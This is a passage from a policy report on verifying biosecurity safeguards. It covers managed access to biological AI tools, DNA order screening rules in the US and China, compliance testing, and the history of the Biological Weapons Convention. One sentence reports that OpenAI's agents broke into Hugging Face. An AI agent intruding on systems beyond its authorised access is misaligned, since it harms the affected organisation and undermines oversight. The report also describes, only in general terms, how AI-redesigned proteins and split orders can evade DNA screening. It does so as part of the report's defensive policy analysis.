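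Even an honest result can become outdated without any change to the model. A tool that was safe to publish when only specialists could operate it may be less safe once AI agents can, and Lee and colleagues found that agents can already manage the first steps. Once a tool is published, its developer cannot respond by tightening access, as the developer of a hosted tool could.

### Vetted access and controls on data

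Developers who don't want to publish a risky biological model can still let scientists use it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers sort models into tiers by risk and give only validated users access to those that add to biosecurity risk. Universities often lack the money to host a model for others, so NTI asks funders to provide free or low-cost computing to developers who follow suitable procedures. This support is probably essential, because without it, publishing the weights will often be the cheapest way for a laboratory to share its work.

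*BioTIER* (2026) proposes graded risk levels with different access for verified researchers, and criticises policies that assume a model is either public or private. Anthropic already distinguishes between levels of access. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a useful step in drug development, but said it did not offer protein design for general access in its most capable model.

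A hosted biological model can also have its own filters. Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, describe an early screening method for tools that design binding proteins. It checks the target that a user submits rather than the protein the tool designs, because a new protein may not resemble anything in a database of known threats. The method is a proof of principle and so far covers only this kind of tool. If a developer published the tool, users could remove the screen, so it works best alongside vetted access.

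Foreign inspectors could easily confirm that a developer had not published a model's weights on its own site. They could also apply for access with weak credentials and see whether the developer turned them away. They would need the developer's records to learn whether it had vetted everyone else properly. Disputes could also arise if the developer rejected qualified foreigners. An American company might turn down a Chinese virologist because the applicant failed a reasonable check, or because the company wanted to protect its country's lead in biotechnology. The parties would need common criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

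The same approach could apply to data. Guerra told Axios that legitimate scientists should be the ones who access "the most misuse-relevant datasets". Managed access to human genome data is a precedent. It protects privacy and security, and Guerra says in her RAND interview that it does not prevent legitimate research. Data controls would also restrict an important input, since Epoch AI's researchers think progress in biological models depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power.

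Controls on biological training data would have to be narrow. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, supplied training data for 159 of the 1,009 models whose data Epoch AI could identify. Restricting access to it would obstruct ordinary biology and would not affect the copies that laboratories already hold. Controls make more sense for new experimental results that would help a model predict or improve dangerous traits. An outsider could check whether such a dataset was publicly available and whether its host asked applicants for credentials, but not whether an approved user had passed on a copy.

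### The dispute over open release

Restrictions on open release would affect companies and countries unequally. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers cited by CBS News say this is narrowing the gap with the United States. Since American companies offer the strongest closed models, Beijing could see a rule against open releases as an attempt to slow its industry. The US reaction to Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot, gives Beijing some reason for suspicion. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), the model's combination of strong coding, low cost, open weights and few safeguards alarmed US national security officials, and Washington is weighing restrictions on Chinese models.

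Open models have powerful American supporters too. In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA credited them with bringing less wealthy organisations into AI research and reducing the market control of a few large developers. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness helps defenders find and fix weaknesses.

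The companies have a good example from cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation because Claude's safeguards had mistaken their work for an attack. The argument is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. But interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that the safeguards on AI coding agents often restrict biologists' harmless research too. A scientist with an open model can inspect it, adapt it and keep using it without asking a company in another country for permission.

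These benefits are a reason against a general ban, but they don't require the release of every model. Guerra wants "managed access and not blanket prohibitions", and Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, thinks safeguards on open models are unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse. Together these views support restricting only the most hazardous releases. The great majority of biological models would remain unrestricted, as would China's general-purpose models unless they crossed an agreed threshold.

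It is hard to know which models those are. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a catalogue can record a model's size, availability and reported safeguards without showing what the model can do. Researchers have published few direct measurements of biological models' dangerous abilities, and few people have the skills to make them. Until researchers know more, governments could begin with new models built to design or modify viruses that infect people, and require developers to host them and give access only to vetted users. Vaccine researchers would bear much of the burden. If the vetting did not admit qualified foreigners promptly, the Chinese and American governments would each have grounds to suspect that the other was using biosecurity to hold back foreign laboratories.

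## Screening DNA orders as a checkable commitment

Nobody can recall a published AI model, but most people would have to order DNA or RNA from a specialised company to make what it designs, and governments can regulate those companies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that US–China talks on AI should therefore cover screening these orders, which it calls "narrow, relatively verifiable, and plausibly a win for both sides".

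If that is right, screening is the safeguard closest to becoming an enforceable international rule. One clear advantage over safeguards on AI models is that an inspector can test a supplier by placing an order. But the United States and China have not agreed on a screening rule, and neither yet requires all its suppliers to screen.

### From order to delivery

Suppose a university laboratory needs a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a diagnostic test. The laboratory uploads the sequence to a supplier's website, and a supplier that screens would typically do the following:

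1. Software compares the order with databases of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material.
3. If either check raises a concern, a trained member of staff reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it.
4. The supplier fills, delays or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities.
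5. The supplier keeps a record of the order, the customer and the decision.

A match in the first step doesn't necessarily mean that an order is dangerous. The laboratory's order should match because the gene comes from a dangerous virus, but the work is harmless. Other orders match by accident, since harmless genes can share short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones. Under the 2024 US screening framework, suppliers were asked to check every 200-nucleotide window of an order (a nucleotide is one letter of the genetic code). They could exempt matching sequences that pose no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

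ChinaTalk considers the customer check the hardest part. A supplier can confirm that a university exists and that the buyer works there, but it has much less evidence about what the buyer will do with the material. ChinaTalk suggests that China may have an advantage because it already verifies the identity of most of its population. Identity checks would help catch buyers who use false names, but not a real scientist who intends harm.

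If the earlier steps fail, investigators could use the record to trace a dangerous organism back to the people who ordered its parts, even if no single order had looked suspicious. Auditors could also examine the record.

### Voluntary standards and shared tools

Synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. In 2009 they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members commit to screening gene orders and customers. BGI Bio-Solutions, a Chinese company, joined in 2017. GenScript, another large supplier with links to China, is also a member. The consortium depends on membership fees and goodwill. According to ChinaTalk, the IGSC can't compel other companies to screen, audit their compliance or penalise evasion.

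Two non-profits based in Switzerland provide screening tools that suppliers in any country can use. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers the Common Mechanism, an open-source program for checking sequences. SecureDNA runs a free screening service that uses cryptography to compare an order with its database while keeping both confidential. These tools could make an international rule easier to accept. For example, a Chinese supplier could run the Common Mechanism on its own computers without sending customers' orders to an American company, and foreign inspectors could read the same code.

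An international standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, covers the production of synthetic genes and includes biosecurity requirements. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to, but two governments that wanted a common rule could refer to it instead of negotiating every requirement from scratch. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends aligning US policy with ISO standards to make domestic requirements enforceable and extend their reach abroad.

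### The campaign for a legal duty

Suppliers that screen orders compete with others that save money by not screening. Partly for this reason, several large suppliers, including Twist Bioscience, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks, support a US law that would apply to the whole market.

On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists and national security experts published an open letter to US legislators. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, Semafor reported. In the letter, reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories ask Congress to act within its current session to mandate screening of orders for DNA, RNA and the machines that make them, and record-keeping by suppliers. They describe the evidence on what AI means for present-day threats as "genuinely mixed", but say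 the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

The AI executives gave up little by signing, because the costs would fall mainly on synthesis companies. The synthesis companies' support is more persuasive, although those that already screen would gain from a law that raised their cheaper competitors' costs. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks for US policy. The letter's signatories also ask nothing of other governments, whereas NTI and CACDA addressed their joint call for mandatory screening to every country.

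### American rules in late 2026

The US government first published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Under the framework of April 2024, anyone who received federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. An executive order in May 2025 required federal agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

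The replacement took so long that suppliers could not be sure what to prepare for. On 13 October 2026, the screening standard was due to change from checking whether a sequence resembles something on a government list to checking whether it could do something dangerous. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

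The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the executive order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

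NIST will test both the software and the suppliers, whereas the earlier system relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied. A violation can lead to an immediate loss of federal funding and up to five years of ineligibility. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

In this report's terms, the policy is a binding national rule with verification and enforcement, but it covers only part of the market. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A future administration can revise the policy, and NIST needs funding to carry out its duties. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, relays doubts from American specialists who otherwise welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time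 with uncertain funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that suppliers would extend the checks to all their customers, which the policy encourages but does not require.

Two bills in Congress would close much of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Congress, 2026), in January. It would require screening by anyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Commerce Department would have to write the rules within a year and review them at least every two years. Auditors would check suppliers' work and run adversarial tests at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem before losing its certification.

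Courts could order violators to stop and to pay damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company. A large supplier could easily afford that, so losing certification might be a stronger deterrent, since federally funded customers would have to buy elsewhere.

Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan introduced a narrower House bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August. It keeps mandatory screening and a federal list of sequences of concern, but leaves out the Senate bill's wider review of biosecurity oversight. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants the two bills combined and passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

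### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain published screening guidance on 8 October 2024, but suppliers don't have to follow it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that every £1 Britain spends on screening would avert £3.50 in losses. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders. New Zealand also has an initiative under way, according to Hopkins.

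China has no national law that requires suppliers to screen orders. The closest provision, Article 63 of its Biosecurity Law, directs state departments and military bodies to strengthen their monitoring of people who obtain, make or transfer organisms, toxins, equipment or technologies that terrorists could use. According to ChinaTalk, officials could plausibly interpret parts of the law as calling for screening. However, Article 63 places the duty on government bodies, and it does not mention DNA orders or specify what a supplier must check. Beijing would probably need to issue more detailed rules before a foreign government could accuse a Chinese supplier of breaking them.

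The largest Chinese suppliers would have little difficulty adapting, since IGSC members already promise to screen. China also has reasons to act regardless of what the United States does. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese AI models perform about as well as leading Western ones on tests of biological knowledge but have much weaker safeguards, and China does not want a pandemic to start on its territory.

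### How much of the market already screens

ChinaTalk says that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, and that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. It cites no source for either number.

The 80% matches the IGSC's long-standing estimate of its own members' share of gene synthesis capacity. If that is the origin, the figure is an industry group's description of itself and does not measure how well its members screen. NTI (2023) went further, saying that centralised suppliers that screen produced nearly all synthetic DNA. The 34% could come from IBBIS's *Global DNA Synthesis Map*, which shows where suppliers are and how they screen, but ChinaTalk does not make the connection. Neither number is reliable enough to serve as the baseline for an agreement. Nobody can combine them to work out how many unscreened orders go to China, because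 the 80% is a share of capacity and the 34% is a share of companies.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. In a market of ten suppliers, for example, three large ones might receive 80% of the orders while seven small ones share the other 20% equally.

| Who screens | Share of suppliers | Share of orders | Suppliers that don't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three large suppliers | 30% | 80% | 7 |
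| Only the seven small suppliers | 70% | 20% | 3 |
| Everyone except one small supplier | 90% | About 97% | 1 |

A government that wanted to look good could report 80% in the first case and 70% in the second. In all three cases, an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them. ChinaTalk argues more generally that a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap.

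Higher coverage does help if attackers don't know where the gap is. Someone who picked a supplier at random would choose one that screens orders 30% of the time in the first case and 90% in the last, and each order placed with such a supplier could lead to a police report. The share of suppliers that screen is therefore a better guide to an attacker's chances, while the share of orders screened shows how much ordinary trade is checked. Governments could report both, although ChinaTalk warns that companies are reluctant to disclose order data and that many tiny suppliers can distort a count of companies.

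Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on biosecurity, sets out its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to suppliers that screen, barely meeting both would still leave about 28 unreliable suppliers in every 100, including 20 that don't screen and 8 that screen badly. Meeting the targets would be a big improvement, but a determined attacker would still have many suppliers to try.

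### How inspectors could check compliance

Certification is the simplest evidence for a foreign government to use. An approved body examines a supplier's software and procedures, and suppliers that pass go on a list. Any government could see how many of a rival's suppliers had certificates, and S. 3741 would require an annual report to Congress on that number. But a certificate mainly shows that a supplier could screen properly on the day of the examination. The supplier could later switch off the software to speed up deliveries.

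Publishing the list could also help attackers find suppliers that might let a dangerous order through. Sentinel Bio wants it to be hard for attackers to tell which suppliers those are, but buyers need to know who has a certificate. The list wouldn't identify them exactly, because a supplier without a certificate may still screen. Governments could reduce the risk by publishing the names of certified suppliers and sharing details of failed tests only in confidence.

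Auditors could learn more from the records by choosing past orders at random, running the sequences through the software again and checking whether someone properly reviewed the flagged ones. Auditing across a border is harder because a list of orders can reveal a company's unpublished research. The foreign government could instead choose the order numbers, and the host country's auditors could examine those records and report only the results. The foreign government would still have to trust the auditors, and an audit cannot find orders that a supplier never recorded.

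Authorised test orders avoid some of these problems. A tester poses as a customer and orders a sequence that should trigger screening but could not cause harm. If the supplier agrees to fill the order without asking questions, it fails the test. Such tests are useful because companies do not always keep their promises. According to ChinaTalk, past reporting has exposed suppliers willing to ship fragments of dangerous pathogens with very little scrutiny.

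As with tests of an AI model's refusals, a long run of successes is evidence of a low failure rate. If a supplier caught 29 test orders in a row, that would be good evidence that it catches at least 90% of orders like those in the test. Inspectors could test every supplier in the ten-company market with 290 orders, which is a manageable number. A stricter standard would need many more, and a supplier could learn to recognise testers who always used the same names or addresses.

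A rival state's inspectors could not safely place test orders on their own. A secret Chinese order for suspicious DNA from an American company might be illegal, and the FBI could reasonably mistake it for an attempt to get a weapon. The two governments would have to authorise the tests in advance without telling suppliers when to expect them. For example, they could agree on harmless test sequences, let the foreign side choose the suppliers and dates, and have a neutral organisation such as IBBIS place the orders. Neither side would need to see a customer's records or a company's secret software. Testing suppliers this way is much easier than checking an AI model's filters, because a foreign tester would want access to an unreleased model and the developer's list of exempt customers.

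ChinaTalk suggests a more modest start, with each government reporting how many orders its suppliers screen, how much of the market they cover and how many orders go to human review. These figures would be easy to exchange but hard to interpret without tests. A supplier that flags 2% of its orders may be more careful than one that flags 0.2%, or it may have worse software or different customers. Governments would be much less willing to share details of suspicious orders, so ChinaTalk expects each country to deal with its own flagged customers privately, at least at first.

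### Redesigned sequences, split orders and benchtop machines

A supplier can follow every rule and still miss a dangerous order if the rules are out of date. Researchers reported in Science in October 2025 that some proteins redesigned with AI could evade screening software in computer-based tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies distributed fixes before the study came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The proposed remedy is software that predicts what a sequence does instead of only checking whether it resembles known threats. S. 3741 would have NIST research and prototype such models. An international rule would have to require regular updates and retesting, because screening software certified in 2025 might not catch designs that AI could produce in 2027.

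Someone could also split an order so that no part of it looks dangerous. If all the parts are in one order, the supplier can judge them together. Researchers led by a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed an algorithm that estimates how difficult it would be to assemble the parts into a known toxin sequence. According to the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức TTXVN, it identified every disguised sequence in the test data with no false alarms. It may not do as well on real orders, which are far more varied.

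If the parts are ordered from several suppliers, no single company has enough information to detect the threat. S. 3741 would address this with a shared system to which suppliers could send information about potentially dangerous orders without exposing customers' private data. The system would cover companies that sell in the United States, so an attacker could still place part of the order elsewhere. American and Chinese suppliers would need a common system, or two compatible ones, to detect an order split between them. This would require much closer cooperation than exchanging annual totals. Such a system is becoming more important because, according to Monrad and colleagues, advances in assembling DNA from short pieces have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own.

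Benchtop synthesisers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it from a supplier. ChinaTalk says they are "not yet magic pathogen printers", and commercial suppliers are still cheaper and can make longer sequences. The new US policy requires machines sold to federally funded buyers to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Foreign inspectors could test this by buying a machine and trying it. But the rule covers only new machines. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many older ones are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines.

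Gronvall also warns that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. Even perfect screening of every supplier and machine would leave some ways to make a dangerous organism. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

### Reaching suppliers in other countries

A country with many customers can influence foreign suppliers without a treaty. S. 3741 would apply to any company that sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States, and its definition makes no exception for companies based abroad. Hopkins argues that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening worldwide through economic incentives more than through diplomacy.

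Market access could give suppliers a commercial reason to accept inspection by a foreign government. If a Chinese supplier applied for certification to sell to federally funded American laboratories, NIST would test its screening. China could set the same condition for American suppliers that sell to Chinese laboratories. Each government would then have evidence about some of the other country's suppliers and could shut out those that failed. China might suspect NIST of failing Chinese companies to protect American ones, so both countries would do better to use the same standard and tests.

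This method would not reach a supplier that sells only within its own country. S. 3741 also would not clearly cover an American company that sold only to foreign customers, because the bill defines suppliers by their sales to people in the United States. NTI wants Congress to include sales to foreign customers. To cover Chinese suppliers that sell only within China, the United States would still need China to pass a screening law and allow test orders to check that companies obey it.

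## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties show

If China let foreign testers place orders with its DNA suppliers, it would accept more outside checking of its biology industry than the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has required of any country. The BWC's members have debated ways to verify compliance since the early 1990s but have not adopted a binding one. By contrast, international inspectors visit ordinary factories every year under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators of checks on AI safeguards would face many of the objections that prevented binding checks under the BWC.

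### A ban that depends on purpose

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has 189 parties, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Under Article I, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it already covers a virus designed with AI.

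The drafters defined the ban by purpose because a list of forbidden organisms would have gone out of date and obstructed ordinary medicine. But purpose is hard to inspect, because a laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine can use the same strain and fermenters as one preparing an attack. Counting the material helps less than it does with warheads or nerve gas, because a small legal sample of bacteria can grow into a large illegal stock within days. Inspectors have to infer the purpose from indirect signs, such as how much the site could produce, who works there and whether the records support the site's explanation of its work.

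American biodefence research shows how easily defensive and offensive work can look alike. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that US agencies had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, built a small production plant from commercially available equipment, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat a vaccine. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control specialists disagreed, and a foreign inspector who came across it unexpectedly might well have reported a weapons programme.

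A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V, which commits members to cooperate in solving problems. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and members must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But the suspected member doesn't have to let anyone in during consultations, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

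Russia tried both routes in 2022, when it accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Delegations from 89 countries attended the consultative meeting it called, where the United States and Ukraine rejected the claims in detail, according to a US statement in Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*. The meeting ended without an agreed finding. Russia then made the first formal complaint under Article VI to the Security Council, where it could have vetoed an inquiry into its own laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

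The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack with biological or chemical weapons without the Security Council's approval, but not the secret development of such weapons. The rules for these investigations are also in dispute. In October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review, arguing that the core procedures had not been updated since 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

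### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and broke it almost at once. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The network did real pharmaceutical work alongside secret research on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the Western scientists who found this plausible at the time. Other countries could not settle the matter because the BWC gave them no right to visit. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, Meselson led a team to the city.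 They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site on the day of the release.

Other governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. Before Pasechnik arrived, Western intelligence agencies had suspicions and satellite pictures of unusual buildings, but no source who could tell them what went on inside.

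### The visits of the 1990s

Pasechnik's account helped Britain and the United States press Moscow for access. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites that December. Alibek later wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, although his superiors in Moscow wanted a report that found one.

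In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a fuller arrangement, the Trilateral Statement. Each side could visit the others' non-military biological sites, with protection for commercial secrets, and visits to military sites would follow once negotiators had agreed on the rules. Western experts visited several former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994. The Russians chose drug companies' premises, including a plant in Vigo, Indiana, that the US Army had built during the Second World War to fill biological bombs and Pfizer had since used to make antibiotics.

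Negotiators never agreed on the rules for military sites, and the visits had stopped by about 1996. Western experts therefore saw much of the civilian part of the old Soviet programme but not the main military laboratories, including the one at Yekaterinburg.

During the visits, the Western teams saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for civilian work, and they could question the staff. But they could not compel honest answers, and because the visits were reciprocal, Russia could meet each request with a demand of its own. The parties had also left the most sensitive sites until last, so the arrangement could fail before its main question was answered.

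### UN inspections in Iraq

Iraq could not bargain this way. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and sent inspectors with the right to go anywhere. Few countries have accepted such intrusive inspections, and Iraq did so only under sanctions and the threat of force.

Iraq still hid its biological weapons programme for four years. Inspectors visited its main production plant, al-Hakam, early on, but the Iraqis said it made animal feed. The breakthrough came from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said hospitals needed it for diagnostic tests, but hospitals would have used only a tiny fraction of that amount. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced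 anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, it also admitted filling weapons with them. The inspectors had al-Hakam demolished in 1996.

The inspectors then had to establish that nothing was left of Iraq's programme. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, but it had few records to prove it, and the inspectors could not account for all the growth medium. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly because of intelligence, which proved false, that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, much as it had claimed. The inspectors had unusual powers and uncovered a hidden programme, but they could not convince suspicious governments that it had ended.

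### Twenty-one measures that experts thought useful

The BWC's members began their own attempt at verification in 1991, when a review conference set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to examine possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 measures. They judged each by criteria that included its strengths and weaknesses, its ability to tell forbidden work from permitted work, its cost, and its effects on research and commercial secrets.

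Many of the 21 have a rough counterpart among the checks available for AI models and DNA suppliers:

| VEREX group | Measures | Closest counterpart for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring information | Following publications; following legislation; collecting data on production and transfers; sharing information between governments | Reading system cards, risk reports and national laws |
| Data exchange | Declarations; notifications | Sending other governments test results before a release |
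| Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; instruments on the ground outside a site | Watching a data centre's power use, which reveals little about filters |
| Inspection from outside the site | Sampling; observation; auditing | Sending test requests to a model or test orders to a DNA supplier |
| Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements | Exchanges between national testing bodies |
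| Inspection at the site | Interviews; visual inspection; identifying key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examinations | Interviewing engineers and auditing the list of customers exempt from filters |
| Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident inspectors | Logs of filter changes; embedded evaluators |

The experts found weaknesses in every measure. A satellite can photograph a building but not the contents of its fermenters. A sample can identify a dangerous organism at a vaccine plant that has a legitimate reason to hold it, and might also reveal a company's valuable strain. No single measure could show whether a country was complying, but the experts concluded in their 1993 report that the measures could help to varying degrees and that some would work better in combination. For example, an auditor might notice that a declared vaccine plant buys far more growth medium than its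 sales explain, and then question its staff.

Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of AI when they proposed several overlapping layers of verification. VEREX shows that such a finding may not be enough to bring governments to agreement. Its members did not say that they could catch every cheat, and governments later disagreed about whether verification that would miss some was worth having.

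### The protocol that failed

In 1994 the BWC's members created the Ad Hoc Group to turn the experts' work into a legal text. Its mandate, as *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes it, was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures". After six years of negotiation, its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. It would have required members to declare certain sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants, and accept visits to them. Members could also have requested investigations of suspected breaches, including at undeclared sites. A new international organisation would have run the system.

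Two more governments endorsed the draft Biological Weapons Protocol on the morning of 25 July 2001. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, then told the meeting that his country could not support it "even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) argued that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". A senior official in Washington also said that the draft "added nothing to our verification capabilities", according to USINFO (2001).

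These reasons were not equally strong. The Soviet case gave some support to American doubts about detection. Biopreparat's institutes did real civilian work that they could have shown to visitors, and a state would be unlikely to declare the laboratory where it was breaking the treaty. Fermenters and other equipment with both civilian and military uses were also so common that inspectors could visit only a small share of the sites that had them.

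But supporters did not expect the visits to catch every violator. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Matt Robson, called the withdrawal a serious setback and said countries needed "more confidence that countries are not hiding biological weapons programmes", according to Scoop's *US biological weapons stand a serious setback* (2001). A country that had to make declarations would risk contradicting itself, and investigators could have gone to places it had left out. On this view, Mahley was comparing the protocol with perfect verification, although the real alternative was no verification at all.

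The fear for commercial secrets was better founded than foreign critics tended to admit, because a drug company's production strain can be worth a great deal and a visitor might carry off a sample on a sleeve. But the draft let hosts limit what visitors saw, and British officials who had run practice inspections concluded that hosts could protect such secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention had used the same approach since 1997. American drug companies still opposed routine visits, and the US government had its own reasons to dislike them. Visitors might have asked about the secret biodefence projects that the New York Times revealed six weeks later.

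Mahley told reporters that the BWC's prohibitions remained "the solemn obligation" of its members with or without a protocol, according to USINFO (2001). That was legally correct, but it gave other governments no better way to find out who was complying. The United States promised other ideas instead. Some people saw the decision as "shutting the door" on the negotiations, according to the Acronym Institute.

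The talks might have failed anyway. Iran, China and several other countries still wanted concessions, especially looser controls on exports of biological equipment, and would not agree to a text without them. Because the United States withdrew, nobody found out whether these countries would have backed down. The members never formally cancelled the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and when they set up a new Working Group in 2022, they said the decision did not affect the old mandate.

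### What members report voluntarily

The BWC's members exchange some information. Under confidence-building measures that they adopted in 1986 and extended in 1991, each is supposed to submit a yearly report on its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. This commitment is political and not legally binding. Nobody checks whether the reports are true, and a country that submits nothing faces no penalty.

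In 2018 fewer than half of the members sent a return. The share has since risen to somewhat more than half, but dozens of countries still report nothing in a typical year. Some lack the staff to collect the information. Returns can also be misleading. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchanges in the late 1980s without mentioning its weapons programme.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would make reporting easier. The treaty's small support unit would train officials and improve the online forms, and countries that struggle to complete them could submit partial reports for now. Members would review the forms every five years. They could also voluntarily open sites to each other, though the draft acknowledges that such exercises are "not a substitute for verification". This part of the draft does not provide for checking reports against other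 evidence.

INHR's endorsers want governments to share information about AI and biological threats. The BWC's experience suggests that some governments would report carefully, many would not report at all, and the figures would be least reliable where suspicion was greatest. Other governments could at least compare DNA suppliers' screening totals with the results of test orders, whereas the BWC's members have nothing similar to check each other's reports against.

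### How the chemical weapons treaty differs

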